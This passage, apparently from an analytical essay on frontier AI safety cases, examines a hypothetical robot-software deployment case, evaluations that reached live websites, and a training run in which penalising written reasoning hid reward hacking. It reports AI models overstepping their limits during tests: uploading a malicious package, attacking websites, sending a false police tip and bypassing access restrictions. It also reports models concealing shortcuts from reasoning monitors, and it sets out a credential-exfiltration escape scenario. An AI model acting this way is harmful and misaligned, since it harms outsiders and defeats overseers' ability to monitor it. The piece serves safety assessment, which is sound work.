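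It is unclear what DeepMind used the case for. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. This matters because the reviewers applied the standards of a deployment decision, and some of the gaps they found would be unremarkable in a research paper.

### True enough for which decision?

All models leave things out, so a safety case can't be rejected just because it does too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes a more useful test, based on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a *felicitous falsehood*, a deliberately inaccurate description that helps people understand something. Under this test, the people making a safety case should find each such idealisation and show that it is "true enough" for the decision at hand.

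In the invented case for a coding assistant, the estimate of two live flaws a year depends on an idealisation of this kind, that the scanner and the engineers miss flaws independently. If the real figure is four, the idealisation is false. It is still true enough for a company that can accept anything below five, but not for one whose limit is three.

An idealisation in a safety case can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, whereas a sound analysis errs only on the side of caution. Someone therefore has to estimate the idealisation's error, compare it with the decision's margin for error, and repeat this whenever the decision changes.

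A small team tried the method over twelve weeks on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The company requires that the risk of physical injury be very low and that losses from faulty code stay below $10 million.

The team first asked whether RobotCorp could build on DeepMind's scheming case, much as a carmaker relies on a supplier's evidence about its brakes. It could not, because DeepMind's claim covers use inside Google and assumes Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't have. The claim's threshold for harm is also too high for RobotCorp. Under the reviewers' reading, severe harm starts at $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, so a model could cause a $50 million loss without contradicting the claim. The fifth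 premise fails here because the property the case argues for does not rule out the harm the customer cares about.

The team then limited the agent to the product development team instead of the whole company, and expanded the system description to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings. The revised case relies on additional controls to detect and prevent harmful code and to recover from failures. Finally, instead of deciding whether to deploy the agent, the team considered a less critical decision about whether to invest in developing those controls and gathering evidence about them.

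That last change makes the test easier to pass, which is reasonable because a rough model may be good enough for deciding what to study next. The danger is that someone later cites the same case to support deployment, and its idealisations may not be true enough for that purpose.

At the end, there was still too little evidence that the new controls would work, and the team had not assessed the remaining risk. One open defeater concerns a target of 1 in 10,000, for which the case gives no derivation. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing how often the risk arises. If it were the chance of harm per code change, for example, a company that makes 20,000 changes a year would expect two harmful ones.

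Other challenges concern timing. There may be a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and the agent may become more capable while the claim is supposed to hold. Some of the agent's code will also already be in robots that customers have bought, and switching off the agent doesn't remove that code.

The team found further gaps by comparing the case with British government guidance on risks from human insiders. The case had not considered that the AI system might be a bad influence on employees, or that it might give a malicious person access to systems and data. Both hazards came from a field with its own long list of them, and the method can't show that the case's list is now complete.

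### Tests that reached real websites

Tests of AI agents usually rest on the premise that nothing the model does in the test affects anyone outside it. In April 2026, the reviewers of DeepMind's case described how that premise could fail. In their scenario, a safety researcher gives an agent a test environment with a privileged account and an unrestricted internet connection. The agent finds credentials, sends them to an outside location and sets up a base there. The reviewers rated the scenario moderately plausible and noted that it would not require stealth or situational awareness.

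A similar but less severe case came to light three months later. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions described a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

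The false instructions do not seem to explain all of this. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This is a small, real example of comparing a run that looks like a test with one that looks less like a test. Anthropic concluded that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

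Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further incidents. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. Some of the affected websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic rated these actions less severe than the earlier ones and notified the agencies.

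The fourth premise failed both times, but in different ways. In the summer incidents, the description of the environment was false because it left out a connection. In October, the problem was what the models did with access to live websites. An evaluator could have described every connection and permission correctly and still wrongly assumed that a model would stop when a site refused a request.

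Anthropic found the summer incidents by searching records of past tests, and the October ones through its own investigation. It discovered both sets of failures by looking at what the models had done, not by checking the reasoning behind the tests. Vanhoef similarly found the flaw in the Wi-Fi handshake by reading code instead of the proof.

No known published safety case relied on these tests being contained. Anthropic (2025) had argued that its models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The incidents don't refute that claim, because a false tip to the police is far from a catastrophe. But they show that models can cause harm while people are still collecting evidence about them, a hazard that an argument about deployment can easily omit.

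Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed the summer incidents, describes several changes, including a classifier that monitors for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier detects this, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts of recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox, the software meant to isolate a test. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

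A classifier of this kind is poorly suited to the October incidents, because filling in a form on a website the model is allowed to visit is neither an escape nor unexpected internet access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That change addresses such incidents more directly.

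A good test needs both containment and realism, but strengthening one can weaken the other. Cutting web access protects outsiders, but it also makes the test less like real use, because many customers use Claude with live web access. An evaluator who builds imitation websites instead has to show that the model treats them like real ones.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. This written reasoning is an abstraction, a short description of a much larger computation. It is useful for safety only if bad behaviour tends to show up in it.

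*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened that link in one training run. The run penalized *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning shortcuts, even if it still took them.

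*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see how these figures fit together, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts on some set of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise means it took 126 at the end:

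| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

The number of shortcuts rose by about a quarter, and the number of concealed ones roughly quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the terms would still see a large improvement, and one who counted the shortcuts that the model mentioned would see a small improvement.

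Knowing that the reasoning left out some shortcuts would not have helped much. At the start of training, the reasoning mentioned 88.8% of the shortcuts, so a developer might have divided the number mentioned by 0.888 to estimate the total. By the end, the reasoning mentioned 80, which gives an estimate of about 90, but the true number was 126. The estimate was too low because training had lowered the share of shortcuts that the reasoning mentioned.

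This breaks the second premise, that the description covers everything the system can do. The written reasoning never met that standard, since it left out some hacks from the start. But a gap that grows under training is worse than a fixed one. When a verifier merges green and yellow into "go", the traffic light's faults don't move into the merged state as a result. In a network whose training reward depends on the description, faults can move in a similar way into behavior the description leaves out, even if nobody intends it and the network has no plan to deceive.

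Google discovered the effect because it also measured the solutions themselves, which did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence is limited because the first run was small and the two runs may differ in other ways. The first run also was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often a released Gemini model conceals shortcuts.

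No published safety case is known to have relied on the reasoning of a model trained in this way. According to its reviewers, DeepMind's scheming case rested almost entirely on what the model did in tests. An argument that relies on monitoring a model's written reasoning would also have to assume that nothing in training rewarded the model for keeping things out of that reasoning. The example shows that a developer can break this assumption by accident.

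Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). The reviewers of the 2025 case had asked developers to state their assumptions and to address sandbagging.

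Avoiding the penalty removes one cause of silent shortcuts, but a model may be able to control its written reasoning anyway. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any current model's. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.
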